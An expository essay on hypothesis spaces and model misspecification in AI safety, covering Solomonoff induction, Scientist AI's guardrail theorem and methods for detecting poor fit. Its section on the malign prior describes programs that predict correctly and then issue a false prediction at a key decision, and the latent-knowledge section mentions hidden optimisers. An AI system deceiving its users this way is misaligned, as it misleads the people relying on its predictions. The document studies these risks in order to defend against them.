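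Supporters often present the method as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Sterkenburg doubts this. The guarantee requires only some positive weight on every program, and mathematicians can define the same family of priors without mentioning program length.

### Why nobody can compute it

Sterkenburg adapts an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose a program could learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. We could then generate a sequence like this:

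1. Run the predictor on the bits so far.
2. Write down a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less.
3. Repeat.

For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor therefore never learns the sequence, even though the sequence is computable. This means no computable method can predict every computable sequence. Solomonoff's method can, but it is not computable.

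A computer could try to approximate the total weight of all programs that reproduce the data by running every program for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that succeeds. The total can only rise, but nobody can tell how much further it will rise, because a program that has printed nothing for a year may still print the data. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall, and more computing can temporarily make it worse.

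Any real system has to limit its hypothesis space, and it then loses the guarantee for all computable sequences. Sterkenburg describes a dilemma that Neth posed in 2023. When critics object that the prior depends on the choice of programming language, supporters reply that different versions of the prior agree in the long run. When critics object that the prior is not computable, supporters offer approximations. But approximations of different versions need not agree in the long run.

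A common compromise is to consider only programs up to a certain length and running time. Even this is demanding, since there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 80 trillion years.

In the discussion under Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one commenter argued that the compromise keeps the important property, because the system still does almost as well as any program within the limits. Another replied that a limit on running time would usually exclude a full simulation of our universe, leaving shortcuts that predict well but might not be theories of how the world works. The first commenter answered that most science outside particle physics consists of shortcuts. This is a fair defence for ordinary prediction, but a guardrail also has to evaluate actions that nobody has tried,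 where a shortcut may stop working.

### A predictor inside the world it predicts

Solomonoff's method treats the world as a sequence that comes from outside the predictor. But a real predictor runs on a computer in the world, and people act on its answers. If Solomonoff's predictor were part of a world, that world would include behavior no program can compute, so the predictor's hypothesis space would not contain the true hypothesis.

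Limits on running time create a similar problem. Suppose a predictor runs a thousand programs for up to an hour each. A program that simulated the whole world, including the predictor, would have to reproduce up to a thousand hours of computing within its own one-hour limit. Cohen's point that an imitator can be bigger than the person it imitates doesn't help here, because the predictor is part of the world it is modeling and so can't be bigger than it.

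Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, solve a version of this problem for agents that have to predict one another. They give every program access to a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return a random answer.

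Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would then always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong, because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes with probability one half, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle may answer randomly in that case, so there is no contradiction.

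The hypothesis space then consists of programs with access to the oracle. An agent that chooses the best actions according to its beliefs about these programs is also such a program, so other agents' hypothesis spaces can include it. This gives the players in a game a grain of truth without the paradox that Demski and Garrabrant described.

No computer can implement the oracle exactly. A computation can approach one in the limit, but this doesn't give a practical predictor. Leike and colleagues also note that an agent whose hypothesis space contains the truth may still never learn to act well, for instance if it never tries an action it wrongly believes is terrible. Their result about reaching near-equilibrium play applies to agents that pick a hypothesis at random from the posterior and act on it for a while.

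### Programs that contain reasoners

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior might be *malign*, meaning that programs containing intelligent beings could gain enough weight to manipulate its predictions. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops the argument, which needs five premises:

1. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws for long enough that intelligent life evolves in it.
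2. Some of its inhabitants realise that people in other universes may use Solomonoff's prior for important decisions, and want to influence those decisions.
3. They have enough computing power to work out what those people observe, and can control the part of their own universe that the program prints.
4. They produce correct predictions until an important decision comes up, and then a false one that serves their goals.
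5. Such programs have at least as much total weight as the honest programs that fit the same data.

The fifth premise is the hardest to assess. An honest program has to specify the laws of physics and then pick out one sensor from everything in the universe, including the insides of stars and clouds of dust. Inhabitants who want to influence decisions only have to consider sensors that decision-makers use, which could save many bits. Here is an example with invented lengths:

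| Part of the program | Honest | Malign |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting conditions | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Where to read the output | 400 bits | 150 bits |
| Which decision-maker to target, and when | None | 200 bits |
| Total | 900 bits | 850 bits |

The malign program starts with 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times the weight of the honest one. But if reading the malign program's output takes 250 bits instead of 150, the honest program has that advantage instead. Nobody knows the real lengths, and they depend on the programming language.

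Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously because Solomonoff's prior doesn't take into account that the predictor runs on a computer. A person who knows that intelligent beings build predictors and connect them to sensors would not be surprised to find one running on a computer. Solomonoff's prior treats this as a coincidence and assigns the honest program a lower probability because of it, which gives the malign program a chance to outweigh the honest one.

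Wyeth still lists several obstacles. The other universe must be simple, produce life fairly early, and have enough computing power to simulate ours. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals who want different predictions. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist objects that the inhabitants would have to understand the predictor using less computing power than the predictor uses. One reply was that this is quite possible, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

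The best reply, I think, concerns the third premise.

A program's output has no effect on the universe it simulates, so inhabitants who try to control that output get no feedback. They can't observe which part of their world the program prints, or whether a given event there becomes a 0 or a 1. Defenders of the argument answer that the inhabitants could influence many likely outputs at once, and that success in even a tiny fraction of cases might outweigh the honest programs.

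The bound on total prediction loss also limits how often malign programs can badly distort predictions. If the honest program is 900 bits long and makes no errors, malign programs can push the probability of the correct next bit down to one half or less at most 900 times. But this limit doesn't help much if a single false prediction about harm is enough to cause a catastrophe. Wyeth concludes that the argument for a malign prior has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

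### Statements as variables and programs as theories

Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, aims for much of this generality in a system that people could build. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues wanted to allow theories of any length and favour shorter ones, but they left open which language to write them in.

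The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit LawZero, gives a more definite answer. Its variables are statements in natural language, mathematics or code, each of which is either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, and so does a statement that a particular person prefers red, but "Red is the best color" does not.

Before training, a separate process sorts the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records who said something, where and when. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the system learns only that the website made this claim. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the system must weigh the evidence to judge whether the claim is true. The 2026 paper sets requirements for this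 sorting but doesn't provide an algorithm.

A theory is a program that describes causes. Given any statement, it returns a finite list of other statements that affect whether the statement is true, along with a rule for combining them with random noise. For "the street is wet", the list might include "it rained" and "a pipe burst". A program can do this for infinitely many statements, but a written list of equations could not.

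The prior must give every theory a probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues suggest favouring theories with short descriptions but don't specify a formula. The designers therefore choose the language, the form of the theories and the prior, while the sorting process determines what counts as evidence.

The paper also addresses one part of the self-reference problem by treating the system's published answers as variables that can affect later events. Suppose that forecasting a bank run with a probability below 50% keeps depositors calm, and the real chance is then 10%, while a higher forecast causes panic and makes it 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both consistent with their own effects. If a high forecast instead led the government to prevent the run, there might be no consistent forecast. In the proposed design, ordinary code outside the neural network chooses among consistent forecasts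 by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. If there are none, it can choose the forecast that is closest to being consistent.

### From an expressible theory to a usable one

Requirement 3.11 of the 2026 paper is realizability, which means that at least one of the available theories is correct. A theory is correct if the prior, conditioned on it, gives the true probability of everything the system models. Bengio and colleagues justify the requirement by noting that theories can use natural language, mathematics and code of unrestricted length. They cite the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Every known scientific model should therefore be expressible as a theory of this kind.

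However, the theory is required to be correct, and all known scientific models may be approximations. The Church–Turing thesis is about methods of calculation and doesn't imply that nature is computable. Sterkenburg treats the claim that nature is computable as a separate, physical thesis and considers it hard to evaluate.

Even if a correct theory is expressible, its prior may be too low to be useful. Suppose the delivery robot's space now includes the true theory, but that theory takes 30 more bits to describe than theory A, which puts the risk on ice at 1%. Each icy delivery provides about 2.3 bits of evidence for the true theory on average, so it takes about 13 icy deliveries to become as probable as A. If one delivery in 1,000 is icy, that means about 13,000 deliveries. A guardrail with α at 0.0005 would start to take the true theory into account after about eight icy deliveries, by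 which time the robot would probably have injured about four people.

The system also has to find the theory. Bengio and colleagues propose a second trained model, the *Explainer*, which generates small sets of statements that might explain the answer to a question. The main network, the *Predictor*, estimates how likely those statements are, and the system averages over several sets. If the Explainer never generates a statement about the relevant hazard, the average won't include it. The Explainer has to evaluate whether each claim in the data is true, but that doesn't cover a hazard nobody has mentioned.

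When statements serve as variables, a theory may also lack a variable it needs. Suppose an undiscovered virus causes a rash and, months later, heart failure. A theory with no variable for the virus might treat the rash as the cause of the heart failure. It would predict well until someone cured the rash with a cream, and would then wrongly predict that the patient's heart was safe. Natural language can describe the virus, so a better theory is expressible, but the system still has to come up with it. Natural language can also express a concept that takes a million words to define, but a prior that favours short descriptions would penalise any theory that had to define it. Bengio and colleagues expect to need a formalism that handles abstraction better, and leave this to later work.

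### Safety relative to the posterior

The design uses the Predictor as its own guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing this answer, the system estimates the probability that releasing it would lead to harm and compares this with the probability of harm if it gave no answer. It estimates a 30% chance of harm from releasing the answer, which is far too high, so it withholds the answer.

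The paper's main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would substantially raise the probability of a specified harm despite the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ R × C

Before training begins, some share of the Predictors at each level of training loss is dangerous, and R is the largest such share. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

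They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, and the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all of them occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, one mistaken general belief, such as the belief that growing dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause thousands of these errors.

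The theorem also measures danger using the system's ideal posterior, not the true probabilities. Suppose the posterior puts the risk of injury from driving on ice at 1% when it is really 50%. A Predictor that matches this posterior could count as safe even though half of the deliveries on icy roads injure someone. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

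This limits their answer to the malign-prior argument. They say that a posterior can contain a theory about a malicious agent without becoming a malicious agent, that people could discover such a theory by asking for explanations, and that the theory would raise the estimated risk of harm. Their answer should work if the theory predicts the harm. But the malign program could falsely predict that a dangerous action is harmless, and a Predictor that reported the posterior accurately would then report a low risk.

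### Latent knowledge in words

The paper addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge by expressing hidden causes as statements that people can read and ask about. If a guard writes that the diamond is in the vault, the Explainer has to include "the diamond is in the vault" among the possible explanations for what the guard wrote. Users can then ask about the diamond itself rather than what a guard would say about it.

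Suppose the footage looks normal, but the system thinks there is a 20% chance that someone tampered with the camera. If the diamond has a 99% chance of being there without tampering and a 10% chance with it, the overall probability is:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.812

A user can see that the remaining doubt comes mostly from possible tampering. The training objective penalises answers that are inconsistent with the probabilities of the explanations, which discourages the Predictor from assigning a high probability to tampering and a probability near 1 to the diamond being safe.

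This works only if "the diamond is in the vault" means the same thing to the system as it does to us. To the system, it might instead mean that a person would conclude the diamond is there, as in the human simulator. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system should favour the ordinary meaning because a single fact can explain measurements, translations and reports from many sources, whereas a deviant meaning would need a longer description. This seems plausible for facts that people often check, but for a theft that would fool everyone, the data may contain nothing that favours the ordinary meaning. Bengio and colleagues treat their argument as an assumption to test, and propose checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements.

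Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved the problem. The Predictor's internal representations could contain beliefs that no statement expresses, and its hidden layers could encode facts that never affect its answers. They argue that a hidden optimiser would still have to either appear in the explanations or make many coordinated errors, and their theorem is meant to show that such errors are unlikely. But unexpressed knowledge can matter even without a hidden optimiser. If the network's internal state represents a theft that no available statement can describe, its stated probabilities may be as accurate as those statements allow, and people will still leave the system running.

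## Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A larger hypothesis space is more likely to contain the truth, but its designer can't be sure that it does, so it would help if the system could notice when none of its hypotheses fits the data. It can't tell this from the posterior, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another.

P(e), the overall probability of the data, can be extremely low even when the model is correct, so a low value alone doesn't show that no hypothesis fits. If a coin is fair, for example, every sequence of 1,000 flips has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. To detect a poor fit, someone has to compare the data with what the model typically produces.

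### Where the true model is

The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith divided problems into three kinds. In an *M-closed* problem, where M stands for the set of candidate models, one of the candidates is true but nobody knows which, as in the exploding bandit experiment. In an *M-complete* problem, a true model exists outside the set, but the researcher can't use it directly. For example, an engineer might trust a detailed simulation of the air around a wing, but choose among three quick formulas because the simulation takes a month to run. In an *M-open* problem, nobody can write down a true model. The designer of a household robot faces this kind of problem, since no one has a complete account of how people's wishes lead to their actions.

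Realizability amounts to assuming that the problem is M-closed. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) notes that standard software for averaging over models makes the same assumption by default. When the problem is not M-closed, this averaging eventually selects the single candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence, as Yao and colleagues (2017) note in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* and as Berk's theorem would suggest. Unlike the engineer, who can test the quick formulas against the slow simulation, the robot's designer can test the candidates only against data.

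### Checking a model against simulated data

The usual test is a *posterior predictive check*, which Gelman and Shalizi (2010) describe in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. It works like this:

1. Update on the data as usual.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior.
3. Simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one under that hypothesis.
4. Calculate a *test statistic*, a number that summarises some feature of the data, for both datasets.
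5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times and find the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

Statisticians call this share a *p-value*. If it is very small, the model rarely produces data like the real data.

Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 20 flips, and the model is that the coin is fair and the flips are independent. This model has only one hypothesis, so the first two steps are trivial. One possible statistic is the number of heads, and another is the number of *runs*, which are unbroken stretches of the same outcome.

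| Test statistic | Real data | Average in simulations | Share of simulations at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 10 | 10 | 59% |
| Number of runs | 20 | 10.5 | About 1 in 524,000 |

The model passes the first check and clearly fails the second. Counting runs would also have shown that the flips were not independent for the coin that landed in ever longer blocks. After 127 flips it had produced 85 heads and 42 tails in only 7 runs, while independent flips with the same totals would give about 57.

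A check can reveal a problem with a theory even when the posterior strongly favours it. In the delivery robot example, theory A greatly underestimated the risk on ice, yet the odds still favoured it even after an injury. Only about 1% of datasets simulated under A would include an injury, so a check that counted injuries would cast doubt on A, though A would pass a check that counted customers at home.

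A p-value of 1% does not prove the model wrong, since someone who runs a hundred checks on a correct model should expect about one p-value that low. Gelman and Shalizi stress that passing a check supports the model only if a wrong model would probably have failed it. Statisticians also dispute whether these checks are sensitive enough, because the model is tested on the same data it was fitted to.

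Gelman and Shalizi often use graphs instead of p-values, because a graph can show how the model fails. In one of Gelman's studies, the model assumed that redrawing the districts of a US state legislature shifted its partisan bias by a constant amount. A graph showed that this was wrong, and a revised model showed instead that redrawing the districts mainly reduced bias, whichever party had benefited from it. Gelman had no alternative model in mind before looking at the graph.

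### Whether checking is part of Bayesian reasoning

Gelman and Shalizi argue that predictive checking lies outside Bayesian updating. An ideal Bayesian reasoner is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, but the statistician who wrote them down usually knows that none of them is. A predictive check lets the statistician reject the whole model without having a replacement, which updating cannot do. Physicists were in a similar position around 1900, when they could see that Newtonian physics had serious problems but did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

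Mark Schervish, another statistician, had argued the opposite in 1995. In his view, if your hypothesis space contains every distribution you are willing to entertain, you can't reject it without giving up on probability models. If you are willing to entertain others, you should add them and compute a new posterior. A Bayesian could also say that anyone who counts runs must already suspect that the flips aren't independent, and should give that possibility a prior probability.

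Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every distribution that might be correct, and that a space containing everything compatible with our knowledge would be too unwieldy to use or interpret. They too favour larger models, but they want a check to show where the current model fails.

Both sides would probably respond to the alternating coin by adding a hypothesis about alternation, but they disagree about what should prompt this. The disagreement matters more for an AI system than for a statistician. A robot that only updates by Bayes' rule can't look at a graph and doubt its model, as a statistician who uses the rule still can, so its designer has to add a separate check, such as learning β or the policy-mixing test, and decide what the robot should do when the check indicates that no hypothesis fits.

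### Giving the data less weight

If a model is probably wrong, one response is to learn from the data more slowly. A *tempered* posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η at 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η at 0 the learner never updates. In the first coin example, 100 evenly split flips gave odds of about 800 to 1 in favour of 40% heads over 70%. With η at 0.25, the odds fall to the fourth root of that, about 5 to 1.

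The learner is less overconfident, but only for a while. After 400 flips the tempered odds also reach 800 to 1 and still favour the same wrong hypothesis. In the delivery example, a power of 0.25 would make the guardrail keep theory B for about 1,600 deliveries instead of 400.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024). Once a posterior has concentrated around one hypothesis, any power within a fixed range gives almost the same predictions, whether or not the model is right. So if the closest hypothesis gives badly calibrated probabilities, tempering doesn't fix them. The power can still matter in small samples, or when the posterior doesn't concentrate.

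### How SafeBayes chooses the power

The posterior fails to concentrate in the regression example of Grünwald and van Ommen, whose model wrongly assumed that the noise was the same for every input. In their main experiment, the model could use up to 50 input variables, but only four affected the output. About half the observations were exactly zero. For comparison, they also ran the experiment with constant noise, which made the model correct.

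With the correct model, ordinary Bayesian inference predicted well, found the four variables and estimated its own accuracy correctly. With the wrong noise model, it did badly on all three and underestimated its errors, recovering only after many more observations. Enlarging the hypothesis space from 50 variables to 100 delayed the recovery further, but made almost no difference when the model was correct.

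The cause was again a blend of hypotheses with a better logarithmic score than any single one. After about 90 observations, the blend had outscored the best hypothesis by a margin that would have less than a one in ten trillion chance of occurring if the model and prior were right. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. They could measure it directly because they had designed the simulation and knew which hypothesis was best.

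Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the power from the data:

1. List some powers, from 1 down to 1/256 in their experiments.
2. For each power, go through the observations in order and compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Score each hypothesis by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next observation, and average these scores over the tempered posterior.
4. Choose the power with the lowest total score.

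The third step differs from ordinary Bayesian scoring, which averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. Suppose the posterior is split equally between a hypothesis that gave the next observation a probability of 0.9 and one that gave it 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, which gives an ordinary score of 0.69. SafeBayes averages the two hypotheses' scores, 0.11 and 2.30, to get 1.20. A posterior concentrated on one hypothesis that gave 0.5 would score 0.69 under either method. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior that predicts well only by averaging hypotheses that disagree.

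Choosing the power by ordinary Bayesian methods failed in these experiments because it rewarded the same blending. SafeBayes predicted far better than ordinary Bayes when the noise model was wrong and was competitive when the noise model was right. With the wrong noise model, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy, as expected when half of them carry almost no information. Rianne de Heide later found similar improvements on temperature data from Seattle's airport and air pollution data from London.

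Grünwald and van Ommen explain the result by rewriting the hypotheses. For a small enough power, the tempered posterior is the same as an ordinary posterior over these new ones:

new P(data | h) = P(data | truth) × ( P(data | h) / P(data | closest) )^η

For the closest hypothesis the ratio is 1, so its rewritten version is the truth. Realizability then holds formally, and the usual convergence theorems apply. Computing the rewritten hypotheses would require knowing the truth, but this is unnecessary because the tempered posterior is the same as the posterior over the rewritten hypotheses.

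The method still converges only to the closest hypothesis. This is good enough for squared error in linear regression, but not for the delivery robot, whose closest theory is wrong about ice. Grünwald and van Ommen loosely describe SafeBayes as a predictive check, since it chooses a very low power only if the ordinary posterior is spread over hypotheses that make different predictions. A robot already confident in theory A would get no such warning. In a supplement to the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that SafeBayes cannot solve some problems caused by misspecification.

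*Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) instead sets the power to the smallest value at which the model passes a predictive check, with the log-likelihood as the test statistic. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) proves that this method fails for ordinary linear regression with unknown noise and a standard uninformative prior. A worse fit raises the estimated noise by just enough to cancel its effect on the check, so the p-value is the same whatever the data are. In Le's simulations, the method always picked the lowest power available. The resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97–99% of new observations and were up to 1.9 times as wide as those from a method that tests predictions on held-out data. Le doesn't dispute the results for the more complex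 model of word meanings that Zafar and Nicholls studied.

### Other ways to score and combine hypotheses

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with any loss function that measures how badly a hypothesis does on the data:

weight ∝ prior × exp( −w × loss )

This is *generalised Bayes*, and it becomes Bayes' rule if the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w is 1. If the designer scored the delivery robot's theories only on how well they predict injuries on ice, B would win, but the designer would have to know in advance that ice mattered. Someone also has to choose w, because doubling every loss makes the weights more extreme without changing which hypothesis is best, as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Many of the losses Jewson reviews limit the influence of outliers,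 which could be a mistake in a guardrail if the outliers are accidents. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) concludes that the weights represent beliefs only when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. With other losses, a guardrail couldn't treat B's weight as the probability that B is true.

*Stacking*, the method that Yao and colleagues apply to Bayesian models, chooses the weights that give the best combined predictions on held-out observations. For the fair coin, it would give about two-thirds of the weight to the 40% hypothesis and one-third to the 70% hypothesis, for a combined prediction of 50%, whereas the posterior puts almost all the weight on the 40% hypothesis. In the delivery example, with plenty of data, stacking would give theory B about 10% of the weight and estimate the risk on ice at about 6%. That is better than A's 1% but far below the real 50%, because ice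 is too rare to affect the weights much. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) finds a Bayesian justification for stacking in M-complete problems, but not strictly in M-open ones.

A newer method, from *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025), builds this into the posterior. It chooses the distribution over hypotheses whose combined prediction fits the data best, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. This posterior narrows to the true hypothesis if the model is correct, but stays spread out however much data arrives if the model is wrong in a way that blending hypotheses can improve. The paper compares this with the Hubble tension in cosmology, where the standard model's prediction for how fast the universe is expanding conflicts with direct measurements. More of the same measurements wouldn't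 make cosmologists more confident in the model's best-fitting version.

*Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) tests the approach on a model from nuclear physics. The ordinary posterior's 68% interval contained only half of the observations, and a generalised posterior was also overconfident. The predictively oriented posterior represented the uncertainty much better. Its spread can be a sign that no hypothesis fits, but only where the existing hypotheses disagree.

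### When a neural network estimates the posterior

Many scientific models are simulators, such as a program that generates an epidemic from an infection rate. The scientist who writes the simulator chooses the hypothesis space, and each setting of the simulator's parameters is a hypothesis. The likelihood is often too hard to compute, so researchers run the simulator many times and train a neural network on the results to estimate the posterior, a method called *neural posterior estimation*.

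If the simulator is wrong, real data may look unlike anything the network saw in training. According to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), a standard sampling method that uses the likelihood still converges to the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, which is wrong but interpretable. A network's estimate may not even be interpretable. Kelly, Frazier and Warne (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, attribute the network's poor estimates to extrapolation and to extreme simulations that make training harder. They give more weight to simulations that resemble the real data and use a network designed to tolerate a mismatch between simulator and data.

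How well such corrections work depends on the kind of error. *MA-SBI* (2026) reports results for an earlier method that adds noise to the training simulations. On two test problems with small misspecification, the method closed 97% and 99% of the gap to an ideal estimate. It closed only 20% on a third, where the misspecification was outside the range it was designed for, and made the estimate worse on a fourth.

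Detecting a mismatch is easier than correcting it. Researchers can measure how far real data differ from simulated data, but *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) points out that the size of this gap alone doesn't determine whether they can correct the posterior. Some methods for closing the gap improve predictions by changing what the parameters mean. If a parameter is supposed to represent what a person wants, such a method could make the system better at predicting the person while teaching it the wrong goal.

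### What a check needs to catch a rare danger

All these methods need data from the situations that matter. If the delivery robot has worked only in summer, no check on its records can test what its theories predict about ice. A check also can't expose a gap between real and recorded harm if the observations it uses come from the same faulty records.

Even with data from the right situations, rare harms leave little to check. If a harm has probability θ on each occasion, the chance of seeing none in n independent occasions is:

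(1 − θ)ⁿ

The delivery robot injures someone about once in 2,000 deliveries, so there is a 61% chance of no injuries in the first 1,000. If there are none, Theory A would pass a check that counts injuries. The robot would need to make about 6,000 deliveries for a 95% chance of at least one injury, and it would injure three people on average in that many deliveries.

Someone also has to choose the test statistic. A designer who worries about ice could count skids, which happen more often than injuries and do less damage. But the theories would have to make predictions about skids, and the designer would have to suspect, before the robot hurt anyone, that the model was wrong about ice.

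## Adding hypotheses nobody had thought of

A failed check can show that every hypothesis is wrong, but it doesn't supply a better one. Someone has to think of a new hypothesis, and the system then has to give it a probability above zero. Bayes' rule can't do this, because it never raises a probability from zero. Philosophers of science studied these problems long before AI researchers did, because scientists also choose among only the theories they have thought of.

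### The best of a bad lot

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill warned that two conflicting hypotheses can both account for the known facts, and that "there are probably a thousand more which are equally possible" but which nobody can imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* pairs this with an example from the physicist Pierre Duhem. An experiment that refutes the theory that light is a stream of particles proves that light is a wave only if light can't be anything else, and quantum theory later provided another option.

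Bas van Fraassen turned this worry into an objection to *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of believing whichever available hypothesis explains the evidence best. That hypothesis may be the best of a bad lot, because the true explanation may not be among the candidates. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén examines several attempts to dismiss this objection and finds that none succeeds.

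Peter Lipton proposed comparing a hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true. Suppose you come home to a broken lock and overturned furniture. "Someone broke in" explains what you see better than "nobody broke in", which explains nothing. But by this method almost any explanation, however bad, would beat its negation.

Jonah Schupbach offers another defence. He argues that a form of inference only has to make good use of the hypotheses it is given, so it isn't to blame if they are all false. The same could be said of Bayes' rule in the case of the household robot, which updated correctly but still got its owner's wishes wrong, though this defence doesn't prevent the robot from waking the baby.

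Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that bad lots are common in science. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence at the time as well as the ones they held. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that parents' bodies send particles to their reproductive organs. He didn't consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too, which he calls the problem of *unconceived alternatives*.

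Critics of Stanford's argument reply that one scientist's failure to think of something doesn't show that science as a whole will miss it. Ruhmkorff (2011) defends this criticism in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* and argues that Stanford has not shown that currently accepted theories probably have rivals that nobody has thought of. The reply is less reassuring for an AI system whose hypotheses come from one design team, because a team is much more like a single scientist than like science as a whole.

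### Why "something else" has no likelihood

An obvious remedy is to add a hypothesis called "something else" and give it some of the prior probability. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed such a *catch-all* in 1970. The catch-all makes the list of hypotheses complete, but it can't be updated like the others.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one, so the odds in favour of carelessness rise by a factor of 3.2 million. But both probabilities are tiny, and the inspector begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated.

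Suppose she had given the catch-all a prior of 10% and split the rest equally between the two kitchens. To update, she needs the probability of five positive tests given "something else":

P(e | something else) = sum over unlisted hypotheses h of P(e | h) × P(h | something else)

Contaminated strips would make five positives certain, while strips that never turn positive would make them impossible. The probability of five positives under the catch-all depends on the weight of each unlisted hypothesis, and the inspector can't assign those weights without listing the hypotheses. That probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the posterior on the catch-all could be anything from 0 to 99.9%.

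Shimony thought that the catch-all should not have a numerical prior either, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree. People choose priors partly by comparing theories with one another, and "none of the above" has no content to compare. They describe two ways for a Bayesian to remain open-minded without these numbers:

- **Vocal:** the reasoner writes the catch-all's prior and likelihood as unknown symbols and carries them through every calculation. The probabilities of the listed hypotheses then also contain unknowns, but the ratio of any two does not, because the unknowns cancel.
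- **Silent:** the reasoner leaves out the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the truth being on the current list.

They prefer a combination, in which the inspector reasons silently until someone proposes a new hypothesis. She then takes its prior from the catch-all and recalculates.

### Making room for a new hypothesis

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø gave a rule for this step in 2013, which they call *reverse Bayesianism*. When a new possibility arrives, the old ones keep their ratios. If the newcomer gets probability p, every old probability shrinks by the same factor:

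new probability of h = old probability of h × (1 − p)

If two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a new hypothesis is given 0.2, the first two drop to 0.48 and 0.32, and the first is still one and a half times as probable as the second. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) extends this approach to discoveries that also rule out some of the old possibilities.

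The rule doesn't determine p or whether the new hypothesis gets credit for evidence that came in before anyone thought of it. After two slowdowns, the household robot gave speed a probability of 0.1 and care 0.9. Suppose someone now suggests that the owner wants quiet, a hypothesis under which each slowdown was 90% likely. The robot could give quiet a probability of 0.2 immediately. Or it could go back to the start, give quiet a prior of 0.2, and update the probabilities of all three hypotheses on both slowdowns.

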